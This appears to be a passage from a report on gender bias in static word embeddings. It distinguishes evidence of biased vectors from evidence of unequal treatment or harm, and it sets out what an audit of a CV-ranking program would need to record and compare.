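### Biased vectors, unequal treatment and harm

Bias in word vectors, unequal treatment of people by deployed systems, and resulting harm to those people are separate claims that need different evidence. Evidence for the first is often cited as if it also showed the other two.

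The bias in the vectors themselves is well documented, and those findings also apply to the vectors in deployed systems. A program that loads the English fastText table gets the same vectors that researchers measured.

There is much less evidence that deployed systems built on static embeddings treat women and men unequally. Laboratory tests make it plausible, but the example of a search engine ranking John's page above Mary's is still hypothetical. The best evidence from software in real use concerns the Dolma filter, which removes mentions of women more often than mentions of men. That filter learned its vectors from labelled comments, so the difference doesn't come from the published vectors.

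None of the cases described here shows that anyone missed out on a job, money or visibility because of gender associations in static word vectors. This is only weak evidence that the vectors are safe, because such harm would be hard to notice. Critics of automated hiring told Dastin that applicants might never know an employer had used it.

### What an audit would need to record

Suppose an auditor finds that a CV-ranking program misses more suitable women than suitable men. To find out whether its word vectors are responsible, the auditor would need a record of:

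- the exact embedding file, whether it includes subwords, and any later debiasing or training
- the labelled examples, rules and word lists that the program also uses
- the text of each application, its score, the cut-off for an interview and the recruiter's decision
- each applicant's gender, preferably as stated by the applicant, and a judgement of suitability by someone who hasn't seen the score

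The auditor would then retrain the program with control vectors and leave everything else the same. Random vectors are a poor control because they also remove what the program knows about jobs and skills. A better control would come from the same embedding algorithm, trained on the same text plus a gender-swapped copy. If the original text is unavailable, the auditor could train both versions on similar text and check that the ordinary one reproduces the program's gap. The contribution of gender association in the vectors is then

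gap with ordinary vectors − gap with control vectors

The auditor has to use the labels the deployed program was trained on, because the same vectors can widen a gap with one set of labels and narrow it with another, as fastText did in the abuse detectors of Park and colleagues. The auditor should also repeat each training run several times, since a small difference could be due to chance.

Even detecting the initial gap takes many applications. If the program finds 80% of suitable men and 75% of suitable women, an audit needs about 1,100 suitable applicants of each gender to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (original calculation). An employer with a few dozen vacancies a year could not supply that many, but a company that sells the same program to many employers might.

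The auditor would connect the vectors with harm by rescoring past applications with the control vectors and listing the women who pass the interview cut-off only with the new scores. The recruiters' decisions would show how closely they had followed the original ranking, and so how many of those women may have missed an interview because of the vectors.
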